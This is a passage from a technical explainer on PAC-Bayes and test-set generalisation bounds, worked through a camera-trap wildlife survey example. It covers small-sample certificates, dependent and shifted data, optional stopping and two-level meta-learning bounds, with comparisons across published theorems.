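This limit is the simplest case of a test-set bound, which is an upper bound on the risk of one fixed predictor, computed from its mistakes on examples that were not used to choose it. If the predictor makes k mistakes, the exact version is the largest risk at which k or fewer mistakes has probability at least δ. Foong and colleagues call this the binomial tail bound.

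The table compares it with the two PAC-Bayes forms when the posterior equals the prior, the sample is clean and δ = 0.05.

| n | Exact test-set bound | PAC-Bayes, kl form | PAC-Bayes, square-root form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.975 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| 30 | 0.095 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.058 | 0.17 |

The kl form stays below 1 even with a single example, so "non-vacuous" means little at these sample sizes. A better test is whether the bound falls below 0.5, the error rate of a coin toss. If the predictor makes no errors on the new examples, this takes five examples with the exact test-set bound, seven with the kl form and ten with the square-root form.

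The kl form is larger than the test-set bound only because of the ln(2√n) term, which is 2.4 nats for n = 30. If the survey uses Catoni's form, which lacks this term, and fixes λ = 5n in advance, its certificate for 30 examples with no mistakes is 0.096, almost the minimum. Fixing λ in advance is risky, though, because with three mistakes in 30 the same λ gives 0.45, while the kl form gives 0.36.

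Mistakes also make the exact test-set bound differ from a simpler version, the Chernoff bound kl(r(h), R(h)) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n. The two are equal when h makes no mistakes on the sample. With three mistakes in 30 examples, the exact bound is 0.24 and the Chernoff bound is 0.28.

### A budget for movement

We can also turn the kl form round and ask how far the posterior may move before the certificate exceeds a chosen level ε. If the posterior makes no mistakes on the sample, the answer is

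KL(Q‖P) ≤ n ln(1/(1 − ε)) − ln(2√n/δ)

| Certified risk | n = 10 | n = 30 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.1 nats | 15.4 nats | 63 nats | 686 nats |
| 0.2 | none | 1.3 nats | 16.3 nats | 216 nats |
| 0.1 | none | none | 4.5 nats | 98 nats |

For a certified risk of 0.2, each example adds 0.22 nats to a budget that must cover both the bound's logarithmic term and the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior. The logarithmic term uses up the first 23 examples, so the posterior cannot differ from the prior until the 24th. In the square-root form, it cannot differ until the 73rd, and 100 examples allow a divergence of only 2.0 nats.

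Among posteriors that make no mistakes on the sample, the closest to the prior is the prior restricted to predictors that label every example correctly. Its KL divergence from the prior is ln(1/p), where p is the prior probability of those predictors. With 30 examples, the budget is 1.3 nats, so the survey can certify a risk of 0.2 only if the prior already gave at least 27% of its probability to classifiers that label all 30 photographs correctly. Such a prior had nearly solved the task before adaptation. With 100 examples, the prior needs to give only one part in 12 million of its probability to classifiers that label them all correctly, which leaves room for real learning.

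Mistakes on the sample quickly reduce how far the posterior can move from the prior. At an empirical risk of 0.1, each example adds only 0.037 nats towards a certified risk of 0.2, and the posterior cannot move from the prior until the 171st example.

*Learning inexact alternating minimization for convex problems with quadratic coupling* (2026) evaluates a PAC-Bayes bound for networks trained on computed tomography (CT) data. A similar limit on the KL divergence applies there, but the updates are much larger. The bound's complexity term falls below the trivial bound only if the KL divergence is less than 16N/9 − C, where N is the sample size and C is the rest of the term's numerator. The squared changes in the networks' parameters added up to 3,819, and the bound was uninformative for every prior variance tested. It became informative for a smaller learned update. The CT data also violated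 the theorem's sampling assumptions, so even a small value would not have been a guarantee.

The survey could also leave the pretrained classifier unchanged and use all 30 photographs to test it. If the classifier makes three mistakes, the exact test-set bound is 0.24. Adaptation gives a lower certificate only if it removes all three mistakes within 2.8 nats. Adaptation can help more when the pretrained model is poor. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* describes a case where predictors drawn from the prior have an average risk of 1/4. The PAC-Bayes guarantee for the posterior is below 1/4, so no test of the prior, however large, could give a guarantee as low.

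### How much a better formula could help

The difference between the columns of the first table suggests that a better formula might give a smaller bound. The general PAC-Bayes theorem allows any convex function Δ to measure the gap between empirical risk and risk. Foong and colleagues asked which Δ gives the smallest bound.

For a fixed dataset with known values of r(Q) and KL(Q‖P), no convex Δ gives a smaller bound than the best member of Catoni's family. If the posterior makes no mistakes on that dataset, the best member is the limit as λ goes to infinity.

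The proof shows that every convex Δ satisfies

Δ(r, R) ≤ kl(r, R) + (ln M)/n

where M is the largest exponential moment of Δ, the quantity that enters the general theorem as ln(M/δ). A convex function is the upper envelope of linear functions, and for a linear function the exponential moment has an exact formula. If Δ exceeds kl somewhere, M must therefore be large enough to cancel the advantage. It follows that no choice of Δ can rule out a risk R that satisfies

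kl(r(Q), R) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)]/n

This is the kl form without the ln(2√n) term. For the survey's first posterior, which is 5 nats from the prior and makes three mistakes on 30 examples, the limit is 0.43, compared with 0.49 for the kl form. Even a perfect formula of this type would therefore guarantee an error rate only slightly below the 0.5 of a coin toss.

However, the best λ depends on the sample, and the learner must choose λ before seeing the sample. For random datasets, Foong and colleagues therefore proved a lower limit on the bound's average over samples. For any Δ fixed in advance, this average is at least the average of the kl form without its logarithm. They did not show that any Δ reaches this limit in general.

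A single Catoni bound can be much looser than the lower limit, because no single λ suits both a small and a large KL divergence. In one example, the empirical risk is always 1/2 and the KL divergence is either 1 or 100 nats with equal probability. With n = 30 and δ = 0.1, the best Catoni bound averages 0.94, the kl form 0.89, and the lower limit 0.86. The paper's appendix gives 0.836 for the kl form, which cannot be right because it is below the limit.

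If a learner's valid certificate is already close to the lower limit, trying other formulas of this kind is a waste of time.

### Test-set and PAC-Bayes bounds on small synthetic tasks

Foong and colleagues then tested how tight the bounds can be when everything else is as favourable as possible. Each task was to classify points on a line from n = 30 or n = 60 labelled examples. Each label was the sign of a smooth random function at that point. They kept only tasks with classes of roughly equal size, so that guessing had a risk of about 0.5.

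They trained neural networks on 80,000 such tasks to turn a dataset into a prior and a posterior. Separate networks learned to minimise the average value of each PAC-Bayes bound, and another learned to minimise errors on a held-out test set. One version also learned the function Δ. They then compared the results on 1,024 new tasks with δ = 0.1, varying the share of each dataset used to build the prior or train the test-set predictor.

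The kl form was the loosest of the PAC-Bayes bounds. Catoni's form and the learned Δ gave nearly identical results, both close to the theoretical lower limit. With 40% of the examples used for the prior, they were slightly tighter than any Chernoff test-set bound.

The exact test-set bound was tighter still. Its best result came from training on 40% of the examples and testing on the other 60%, which for n = 30 means 12 and 18 examples. If the predictor makes no errors on the 18 test examples, the bound certifies a risk of at most 0.12 at this δ.

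Although the test-set method had the best guarantee, its predictor's actual risk at the same 40% split was roughly double that of the PAC-Bayes predictor. The PAC-Bayes learner used the first 12 examples to form a prior and then all 30 to form the posterior, while the test-set learner trained on only those 12.

These tasks are far simpler than adapting an image classifier, and all the priors and posteriors were Gaussian. Foong and colleagues wanted to compare the bounds with one another, so they left out the union bound needed to choose the best split after seeing the results. The experiment is good evidence about what the formulas can achieve, but weaker evidence about which method would work best on photographs.

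### The open problems since 2021

Foong and colleagues left open whether some Δ always attains their lower limit. If so, the kl form would be valid without its logarithm, which would settle the question from Langford's 2002 thesis. In several simulations, a learned Δ came very close to the limit. In others the optimisation worked less well, and they say one possible explanation is that the limit cannot always be attained.

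The general PAC-Bayes theorem cannot give a bound that reduces to the exact test-set bound when the posterior equals the prior, because even its lower limit reduces only to the looser Chernoff bound. This does not settle whether another PAC-Bayes bound could.

Later work has clarified the first question but not answered it. In *Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds*, Hellström and Guedj (2023) stress that nobody has proved that the bound holds without the logarithm. They extended the analysis to unbounded losses, where the best Δ depends on how heavy the tails are. For sub-Gaussian losses, the best Δ is the squared gap divided by 2σ². This result also holds only up to a logarithmic term.

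*A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* still called the question open in July 2025. It removes the logarithm when the prior gives equal weight to every predictor on a finite list, but the result is the Occam bound, which a union bound already provides. If the weights are unequal, the penalty in its Rényi bound depends on the smallest prior probability on the list. For example, if the prior gives half its weight to one of 50 classifiers and splits the rest equally, the penalty for choosing that classifier is 4.6 nats, compared with ln 50, or 3.9 nats, under equal weights. The method therefore doesn't help a learner with an informative prior.

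*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (September 2025) explains why the test-set proof doesn't extend to PAC-Bayes bounds. For one fixed predictor, the proof bounds the probability of a large gap directly, which avoids the exponential moment and the logarithm that comes with it. PAC-Bayes proofs need that moment because they average it over the prior.

### Holding out examples or using them all

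Holding out examples has practical advantages beyond a tighter bound. The guarantee covers the single classifier the survey will deploy, without drawing classifiers at random. It also requires no prior and is easier for an outsider to check. *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* retells a scenario by John Langford in which a learner sends a finished classifier to a verifier, who tests it on fresh examples. With a PAC-Bayes bound, the learner also has to send the prior before the verifier draws the sample.

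According to Foong and colleagues, Langford also found in 2005 that test-set bounds beat PAC-Bayes bounds on datasets of about 145 examples.

The argument for using all the examples is that training data are most valuable when there are few of them. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tested this on four datasets of 3,751 to 11,183 examples, removing up to 98% of the examples at random. They compared PAC-Bayes certificates that used all the remaining examples with test-set bounds computed on a held-out tenth. The PAC-Bayes certificates were better once at most 25% of the data remained. Holding out examples also made the classifiers less accurate when data were scarce.

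The test sets differed greatly in size, which may explain why this seems to contradict Foong and colleagues. With 98% of the data removed, the smallest dataset has about 75 examples, so holding out a tenth leaves seven or eight for testing. At the paper's confidence level, even a perfect score on eight examples only certifies that the risk is at most 0.34. Foong and colleagues got their best test-set bound by holding out 60%. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues report similar results with 20% held out, but that is still a small test set. Their experiments show that a small test set gives a poor certificate, but not whether a larger one would have given the better certificate.

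For the survey, the choice depends on whether it needs an error bound to publish or the best classifier. Testing a classifier trained on 12 photographs and then retraining on all 30 does not provide both, because the test-set bound does not cover the retrained classifier.

Unlabelled photographs can help here, and the survey has thousands of them. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, certify a model through a simpler surrogate that already has a good guarantee. Whenever the model is wrong, either the surrogate is wrong too or the two disagree, so

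risk of the model ≤ risk of the surrogate + probability that they disagree

Measuring disagreement requires photographs but no labels. If the surrogate and the model agree on all 1,000 fresh photographs, the second term is at most 0.003 with 95% confidence. The surrogate can be a randomised predictor with a PAC-Bayes certificate, and the model can be the single classifier to be deployed in the survey. Certifying the surrogate still requires labelled examples, so the minimum in the first table still applies.

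### Examples that resemble one another

In all these calculations, n is the number of independent examples. Camera traps often take bursts of frames, so 30 photographs might be six bursts of five nearly identical frames. If a classifier gets each burst entirely right or entirely wrong, the survey has only six independent examples. With a perfect score, the exact test-set bound on the risk is 0.39 instead of 0.095. If the survey used n = 30 anyway, a classifier with a risk of 0.2 would get a perfect score, and a false bound of 0.095, in 26% of samples.

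The simplest remedy is to treat each burst as one example whose loss is the average loss over its frames. That average lies between 0 and 1, so the kl form applies with n = 6, provided the bursts are independent. The guarantee then bounds the expected loss on a new burst.

Partial dependence is harder to handle. If the losses within each burst have a correlation of 0.5, the empirical risk has the same variance as it would with ten independent examples. But putting n = 10 into the kl form would not give a proven guarantee, because the proof must bound the exponential moment as well as the variance.

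In 2012, Yevgeny Seldin and others used martingales to prove PAC-Bayes bounds that require a weaker condition than independence. A martingale is a running total whose next change averages zero, given everything that has happened so far. If each predictor's expected loss on the next photograph is still R(h), whatever the earlier photographs showed, the sum of the differences between its losses and R(h) is a martingale. A bound can then use all n examples even though they are not independent.

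Bursts do not satisfy this condition, because after the classifier gets one frame wrong, its expected loss on the next is much higher than R(h). A martingale bound could still limit the average of these changing expected losses over the sampled frames, but the survey needs a bound on the risk on future photographs.

### Labelling until the certificate looks good

Most of these bounds also require the biologist to fix n in advance. Suppose she instead checks the exact test-set bound after every photograph and stops once it certifies a risk of 0.2. She can stop after 14 photographs without a mistake, after 22 with one mistake, or after 30 with two. A classifier with a risk of exactly 0.2 has less than a 5% chance of passing each of these checks, but an 8.6% chance of passing at least one. If she keeps checking after 30 photographs, that probability rises further.

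A time-uniform bound, such as the version of the kl form that holds for every sample size at once, would let her stop whenever she likes. In *Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds Through Coin-Betting*, Jang, Jun and colleagues (2023) derive such bounds by imagining a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets, before each example, on whether the loss will be above or below a claimed risk. If the claim is correct, the bets are fair, and the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. A claimed risk is therefore implausible if betting against it would have brought the gambler's wealth to 1/δ.

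The PAC-Bayes bound uses the posterior average of the logarithm of the best fixed bettor's wealth. This average can exceed KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) by at most a term that grows like ln √n, so the bound still has a logarithmic term in n. If the posterior equals the prior, the biologist needs 24 correct answers in a row, instead of 14, to certify a risk of 0.2.

Jang and colleagues found their bound tighter than earlier ones in simulations and often non-vacuous with a single sample. But with one correct answer and a posterior equal to the prior, it only guarantees that the risk is at most 0.975. It also improves on the kl form less for mistake counts than for losses with intermediate values, because it can exploit low variance in those losses. *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) gives time-uniform versions of several classical bounds, including the kl form.

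Time-uniform bounds remain valid whenever we stop collecting examples, but they don't solve the problem of near-identical frames. The gambler's bets are fair only if the expected loss on the next example equals the claimed risk, regardless of which examples came before.

### Equal numbers from each class

If the biologist draws 15 photographs with a fox and 15 without, at random within each class, the examples are independent but do not all come from the same distribution. The kl form still holds with n = 30, thanks to a result Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1956, but it bounds the average of the two classes' error rates.

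This average can differ a lot from the risk in the forest. Suppose the average is at most 0.16, the bound for a clean sample when the posterior equals the prior, and 2% of all photographs show a fox. If all the mistakes were on photographs without a fox, the risk could be nearly 0.32. To draw a conclusion about future photographs, the survey team must know the class frequencies or certify each class separately.

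### A different source after adaptation

Suppose the survey adapts its classifier with summer photographs and then uses it in winter. A classifier that recognises foxes by their contrast with dark ground might be right on every summer photograph and wrong on every snowy one. The winter errors would not change its certificate, because every term in the formula comes from the prior, the posterior and the summer sample.

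The proof fails at its first step because that step shows only that a fixed predictor's empirical risk is rarely far from its risk on the source that produced the sample. It does not limit the risk on another source, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Neither more summer photographs nor a posterior closer to the prior would fix this.

If we can limit the size of a shift, the guarantee becomes looser but still holds. Suppose we know that at most 10% of future photographs will be snowy and the rest will resemble the sample. Even if every snowy photograph is misclassified, a certificate of 0.16 rises only to 0.9 × 0.16 + 0.1 = 0.244. The 10% limit has to be justified by evidence from outside the summer sample.

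Verma, Tec and colleagues (2026), in *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning*, give a bound that includes the shift explicitly. They fine-tune a language model on a mixture of real and synthetic conversations, and want it to complete tasks in as few turns as possible. The prior is centred on the pretrained model. If T is the number of turns a task takes, with a maximum of H, the bound has the form

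average T on the target tasks ≤ Σ wᵢTᵢ + C H √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2/δ))/n_eff] + shift

The first term is the average over the training tasks, where wᵢ is the weight of example i and the weights sum to 1. The effective sample size n_eff is 1/Σwᵢ². With equal weights, 30 examples give an n_eff of 30. If five real conversations share half the weight and 25 synthetic ones share the other half, n_eff falls to about 17. Giving more weight to the relevant examples may reduce the shift, but it increases the penalty for moving away from the prior.

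For each policy (way of conducting the conversation) the model might adopt, the average T on the target tasks can differ from the average on the weighted training mixture. The shift term is the largest such difference over all policies. It must cover the worst policy because the posterior depends on the data. The constant C is unspecified, so the bound can't be used to compute a certificate. The theorem also assumes fixed weights, but the training method learns them from data.

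Even with a known constant, the shift term would be hard to evaluate, because it depends on the target tasks and the training sample may contain none of them. The survey would need either a justified assumption about how snow affects its classifiers or labelled winter photographs. With 30 such photographs, it could test the adapted classifier directly, and a perfect score would certify a winter risk of at most 0.095 without a shift term.

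## Learning the prior from earlier tasks

Suppose the wildlife survey has already covered 20 other reserves, and biologists labelled 50 photographs from each. Every reserve is a separate task, with its own vegetation, lighting and camera positions. The biologists can use these earlier tasks to choose a prior that needs only a small update in the next reserve. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn.

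A prior learned this way can come with two guarantees, which people often confuse. One bounds the classifier's risk in the next reserve, and the other bounds its average risk over all the reserves where the survey might work in future.

### This task, or tasks on average

The standard bound applies to a single reserve once the learner has fixed P, as it does with a prior built from any other dataset. The earlier reserves affect only the size of KL(Q‖P). The bound holds even if they do not resemble the new reserve or one another, and their number does not appear in the formula.

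With n = 30, δ = 0.05 and no mistakes on the n examples, the kl form gives an error bound of 0.19 if the posterior's KL divergence from the learned prior is 1 nat, and 0.57 if it is 20 nats.

The average guarantee covers the whole procedure of entering a reserve, labelling photographs and adapting the classifier. It assumes that the earlier tasks are drawn independently from the same distribution as new tasks. This distribution is called a task environment, an idea Jonathan Baxter introduced in 2000. The survey can compute the guarantee before anyone labels a photograph in the new reserve, which could help it decide whether to work there. For the same reason, the guarantee contains no information about that reserve.

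The average risk can be low even when the risk in some reserves is very high. Suppose the adapted classifier has a risk of 0.05 in 95% of reserves and 0.8 in the others. The average is about 0.09, so a guarantee that it is at most 0.1 would be true, but in one reserve out of 20 the classifier would be wrong most of the time. The guarantee does limit how common such failures are, because by Markov's inequality at most 20% of reserves can have a risk of 0.5 or more.

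### A distribution over priors

*A PAC-Bayesian Bound for Lifelong Learning* (Pentina and Lampert, 2013) bounds the average risk by applying the PAC-Bayes argument again, this time to distributions over priors. Before seeing any task, the learner fixes a **hyperprior** 𝒫, a distribution over priors. After seeing the earlier tasks, it chooses a **hyperposterior** 𝒬, which can be any distribution over priors. For each new task, the learner draws a prior P from 𝒬 and uses a fixed rule to adapt it to the support set, producing a posterior Q.

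If the survey has ten candidate priors and the hyperprior gives them equal weight, settling on one of them makes KL(𝒬‖𝒫) equal to ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. With neural networks, P is usually a bell curve over the weights, and 𝒬 is a bell curve over the numbers that describe P, such as its centre.

Let R(𝒬) be the average risk on a new task when the learner draws its prior from 𝒬 and then adapts. Let r(𝒬) be the corresponding average over the earlier tasks, with each posterior's mistakes counted on the sample used to train it. There are two reasons why r(𝒬) might be too optimistic:

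- Fifty photographs may give too favourable a picture of the reserve they came from.
- The 20 reserves may happen to be easier than most.

The proof bounds the two gaps separately, using the average true risk of the posteriors on the earlier tasks as an intermediate quantity. For the first gap, it applies a PAC-Bayes bound to the photographs. For the second, it treats each task, together with its sample, as one example and the prior as the predictor. The loss of a prior on a task is the risk of the posterior the learner obtains from it. The sample size for the second gap is therefore 20, however many photographs each reserve supplies.

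### The two-level theorems

Let there be N earlier tasks with m examples each, and let Qᵢ be the posterior for task i. E_𝒬 stands for the average over priors drawn from 𝒬. The theorem of Pentina and Lampert states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hyperposterior satisfies

R(𝒬) ≤ r(𝒬) + (1/√N) [KL(𝒬‖𝒫) + 1/8 + ln(2/δ)] + (1/(N√m)) [KL(𝒬‖𝒫) + Σᵢ E_𝒬 KL(Qᵢ‖P)] + (1/√m) [1/8 + ln(2/δ)/N]

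The part divided by √N is the environment-level complexity term, and the other two parts make up the task-level term. If the tasks have different sample sizes, m is the harmonic mean of those sizes.

Amit and Meir bounded each task separately with McAllester's theorem and combined the results with a union bound. With mᵢ examples in task i, their theorem is

R(𝒬) ≤ r(𝒬) + (1/N) Σᵢ √[ (KL(𝒬‖𝒫) + E_𝒬 KL(Qᵢ‖P) + ln(2Nmᵢ/δ)) / (2(mᵢ − 1)) ] + √[ (KL(𝒬‖𝒫) + ln(2N/δ)) / (2(N − 1)) ]

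Here the sum is the task-level term and the last square root is the environment-level term.

For the survey, N = 20, m = 50 and δ = 0.05. In the most favourable case, every divergence is zero, so the hyperposterior equals the hyperprior and no task requires any update. The earlier theorem then has an environment-level term of 0.85 and a task-level term of 0.04, which total 0.90 when added before rounding. In Amit and Meir's theorem, the terms are 0.42 and 0.33, or 0.75 in total. Neither theorem could therefore guarantee an average risk below that of a coin toss, even if the classifiers made no mistakes in any of the 20 reserves.

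A newer theorem does better. Zakerinia, Behjati and Lampert (2024), in *More Flexible PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning by Learning Learning Algorithms*, proved a more general result which, for learned priors, reduces to

R(𝒬) ≤ r(𝒬) + √[ (KL(𝒬‖𝒫) + ln(4√N/δ)) / (2N) ] + √[ (KL(𝒬‖𝒫) + Σᵢ E_𝒬 KL(Qᵢ‖P) + ln(8mN/δ) + 1) / (2mN) ]

In the second square root, all 1,000 photographs count as one large sample, so the logarithm and KL(𝒬‖𝒫) are divided by 2mN rather than the 2(m − 1) that Amit and Meir use. When every divergence is zero, the total is 0.46.

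The table gives the sum of the complexity terms for m = 50 and δ = 0.05. In the last two columns, the hyperposterior is 5 nats from the hyperprior, and the task posteriors average 2 nats from their priors.

| Theorem | 20 tasks, all divergences zero | 20 tasks, 5 and 2 nats | 1,000 tasks, 5 and 2 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentina and Lampert | 0.90 | 2.33 | 0.58 |
| Amit and Meir | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
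| Zakerinia and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.22 |

Amit and Meir's bound is tighter than the earlier one for the 20 reserves, but not always. They attribute the improvement to having the divergence under a square root. With 1,000 tasks and every divergence at zero, the earlier bound is 0.14 and theirs is 0.46, because their union bound over tasks makes the logarithm in every task-level term grow with N.

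More photographs per reserve cannot make up for too few reserves. In Amit and Meir's theorem, the environment-level term for 20 tasks stays at 0.42 or more even with unlimited photographs, and it falls to 0.1 only with about 500 tasks. The bound also includes a penalty for updating each posterior on only 50 photographs. Adding reserves does not remove this penalty, which shrinks only if the learner finds a prior closer to the posteriors it needs.

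The complexity terms also limit only the gap between R(𝒬) and r(𝒬), so R(𝒬) itself can be high even when these terms are small. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) applies two-level bounds to language models that must infer a task from a user's prompt. If different tasks lead to the same prompt, the model cannot distinguish them, and some error remains however much data it has. In one example, patients report pain on a ten-point scale. Patients whose severity falls in the same tenth of the range report the same number, so a model given only that number cannot recommend the right treatment intensity for each of them.

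### Which two-level bounds have been non-vacuous

Zakerinia and colleagues compared six bounds on an artificial problem where each task was to separate points in a square with a straight line. The lines varied moderately from task to task, and each task had five labelled points. Their bound fell below 1 with 10 earlier tasks, while the other five, including those of Pentina and Lampert and of Amit and Meir, were vacuous with fewer than 20.

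The bound was non-vacuous in the usual sense of being below 1, but it was well above the error rate of a coin toss. With 10 tasks of five examples each and δ = 0.05, the complexity terms in the theorem add up to 0.84 even if every divergence is zero.

For neural networks, the hyperposterior makes the problem much harder. Amit and Meir used a Gaussian hyperprior with a standard deviation of 2,000 and a Gaussian hyperposterior with a standard deviation of 0.001. Narrowing the distribution this much adds 14 nats to KL(𝒬‖𝒫) for every parameter of the prior. The prior for a network with 20,000 weights has 40,000 parameters, a mean and a variance for each weight, so KL(𝒬‖𝒫) is at least 560,000 nats. With five earlier tasks, the environment-level term would be about 265.

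Amit and Meir's formula for this divergence includes the 14 nats only once, regardless of the number of parameters. They used the bound as a training objective and reported test errors instead of certificates, so the mistake does not undermine their results.

It matters more in Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Meta-learning with Data-Dependent Prior*, which uses the same formula and the same two standard deviations. The paper reports bounds between 0.61 and 0.81 for networks that classify handwritten digits, but these values are not valid certificates. With 10 earlier tasks and δ = 0.1, the environment-level term in its formula alone is at least 1.04, and counting every parameter would make it far larger.

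In 2025, Lampert's group obtained non-vacuous bounds for deep networks trained on several tasks at once. The bounds use the low intrinsic dimension of such networks, meaning that a few adjustable numbers are enough to describe a good solution. They cover only the tasks the networks were trained on, so they don't need the environment-level term that accounts for unseen tasks.

### What the learned priors contain

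Two-level bounds have been more useful for training than for certification. Amit and Meir tested theirs on two sets of tasks made from the MNIST digits. Each task shuffled the ten digit labels in one set and swapped some of the pixels in the other. The learner trained on several earlier tasks with 60,000 images each, then on 20 new tasks with 2,000 images each.

With shuffled names and five earlier tasks, a network trained from scratch misclassified 2.3% of test images. Training with their bound reduced this to 0.9%, and a version of the bound based on the kl form reduced it to 0.75%. When they minimised Pentina and Lampert's bound instead, the error was 83%, because the complexity terms were so large that the network hardly learned from the images. With swapped pixels and 10 earlier tasks, the error was 7.9% when training from scratch and 3.4% with their bound.

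The learned priors also differed sensibly between the two environments. When only the names of the digits changed, the prior had small variances in the early layers, which detect shapes, and large variances in the output layer. Moving a weight adds a smaller penalty to the bound when its prior variance is large, so the network could relearn the names for a new task with little penalty, but not the shapes. When the pixels changed, the early layers had the large variances and the output layer had the small ones.

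In Pentina and Lampert's experiments, the hyperprior affected how quickly the learner benefited from earlier tasks. They used linear predictors for detecting landmines in 29 regions, predicting exam results in 139 schools, and telling photographs of collies from those of 49 other animals. With enough tasks, the learned priors did about as well as existing transfer methods. A narrow hyperprior, with a variance of 1, slowed the learner's improvement until it had seen many tasks. With a variance of 10, the learner improved sooner.

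### The best hyperposterior

In 2021, Jonas Rothfuss and others derived a formula for the best hyperposterior, so the learner doesn't have to search for it. Their method starts from a two-level bound that is linear in the divergences and uses the Gibbs posterior for every task, as Ding, Chen and colleagues (2021) explain in *Bridging the Gap Between Practice and PAC-Bayes Theory in Few-Shot Meta-Learning*.

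For a given prior P, the Gibbs posterior reduces each task's share of the bound to −ln Zᵢ(P)/λ. As before, Zᵢ(P) is the average of e^(−λ r(h)) under P, now with the empirical risk measured on task i. The remaining problem has the same form as the one the Gibbs posterior solves, with priors in place of predictors. The solution is therefore another Gibbs distribution:

𝒬(P) ∝ 𝒫(P) × [Z₁(P) × … × Z_N(P)]^(κ/(Nλ + κ))

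where κ plays the same role for tasks as λ does for examples. A prior gains weight if, before any update, it already gave high probability to predictors that did well on the earlier tasks.

To see how fast this happens, suppose the hyperprior gives probability one half to each of two priors over the three classifiers from the earlier example, 0.80/0.15/0.05 and 0.05/0.15/0.80. Suppose also that in every earlier reserve the classifiers misclassify four, two and none of ten photographs. With λ = 10, Z is 0.085 for the first prior and 0.82 for the second. If κ equals the number of tasks, the exponent is 1/11. One earlier reserve then raises the second prior's probability from 0.50 to only 0.55, and 20 reserves raise it to 0.98. With an exponent of 1, as in Bayes' rule, one reserve would raise it to 0.91.

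### When the earlier tasks had more data

In few-shot adaptation, earlier tasks usually have far more examples than the new one. The two-level theorems above do not cover this case, because they assume that the sample sizes of earlier and new tasks follow the same distribution. If the classifier were adapted to 1,000 photographs in each earlier reserve, its results there would overstate how well the procedure will work with 30 photographs from a new reserve.

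Ding and colleagues proved two bounds for the case where earlier tasks have more examples than the new one. In the first, the learner adapts to all the data in each earlier task, and the bound includes a penalty for the difference in sample size. In the second, the learner adapts to a random subset of each earlier task's data, the same size as the new task's support set, but the bound still uses the empirical risk on all the examples. The second bound needs no penalty for sample size because the learner adapts to the same number of examples in every task.

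They compared the bounds on fitting sine waves, with 20 earlier tasks and five examples in each new one. As they raised the number of examples per earlier task from 5 to 100, the first bound rose and the second fell. The comparison left out some constant terms, so the plotted values are not guaranteed limits on the error. The errors on new tasks followed a similar pattern. Methods that adapted to all the data improved at first and then got worse, while methods that adapted to small subsets kept improving.

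The same analysis connects PAC-Bayes bounds with two popular algorithms that learn a starting point for the weights. Reptile (2018) adapts the weights to each earlier task and then moves the starting point towards the adapted weights. MAML, or model-agnostic meta-learning (2017), looks for a starting point from which a few training steps lead to a low loss. Ding and colleagues replace the hyperposterior with a single starting point p and each posterior with a single set of adapted weights qᵢ. The bound then becomes, up to a constant,

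(1/N) Σᵢ r(qᵢ) + a‖p‖² + (b/N) Σᵢ ‖p − qᵢ‖²

where r(qᵢ) is the empirical risk on task i, and a and b are positive numbers that depend on the variances and on the parameters of the bound. If qᵢ minimises r(qᵢ) + b‖p − qᵢ‖², the gradient of this expression gives Reptile's update. If qᵢ results from a few training steps on a small subset and b shrinks to zero, it gives MAML's.

However, the omitted constant is infinite, because a point mass on a single setting of continuous weights has infinite KL divergence from a Gaussian. The derivation explains why these algorithms resemble minimising a PAC-Bayes bound, but does not give them a guarantee.

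Ding and colleagues also built an algorithm, PACMAML, from their second bound. It keeps a full distribution over adapted weights and avoids MAML's second derivatives, which take a lot of computation. They tested it on photographs of five unfamiliar kinds of object, with one labelled example of each and 80 examples per earlier task. PACMAML classified 50.1% of the photographs correctly and MAML 48.1%, with standard errors of 0.9 points. Rothfuss and others' method, which adapts to all the data, reached 44.6%.

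PACMAML averaged 51.6% accuracy on 12 text-classification tasks with four examples per class, compared with 48.2% for MAML. Adapting the upper half of the language model required 33 gigabytes of memory with PACMAML and 120 gigabytes with MAML.

### Changing the task-level term

Since the two gaps have separate proofs, researchers can replace the bound for one without changing the bound for the other. Alec Farid and Anirudha Majumdar (2021) used uniform stability. A learning rule is uniformly stable if replacing one training example changes the loss on any other example by at most a small fixed amount. Such a rule cannot fit one sample much better than another from the same source, so its stability can limit the task-level gap.

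Other work seeks faster rates, with complexity terms that shrink like 1/m or 1/N instead of 1/√m or 1/√N. Zakerinia and colleagues credit such results to Jiechao Guan and Zhiwu Lu in 2022 and to Charles Riou and others in 2023. An early version in Amit and Meir's appendix shows that faster rates help when each task has enough examples. With 20 tasks, no mistakes and all divergences at zero, the faster task-level term is 0.37 for 50 examples per task, slightly worse than the ordinary theorem's 0.33. With 600 examples per task, it is 0.035, compared with 0.10. The environment-level term in that version is still 0.42.

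Liu and colleagues used several single-task bounds at the task level, including the one by Thiemann and colleagues. They also tried a data-dependent prior. They trained a network on 30% of the data from the earlier tasks, used its weights as the starting point for the hyperposterior, and computed the bound on the remaining 70%. They did the same with each new task's data.

This cut the error on new tasks from between 41% and 56% to about 0.9% when the digit names were shuffled, but raised it from about 2.5% to between 3.6% and 4.0% when pixels were swapped. The improvement with shuffled names is probably partly due to a weak baseline. Amit and Meir had reached an error below 1% in a similar environment without splitting the data, after training four times as long on the earlier tasks.

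In Zakerinia and colleagues' general theorem, the learner chooses a distribution over learning algorithms. Choosing a prior is only one way to choose an algorithm. The algorithms could also differ in their starting point, features, optimiser or type of model. The theorem still contains hyperposteriors, but only to measure how similar an algorithm's posteriors are across the earlier tasks. The learner doesn't need them for new tasks.

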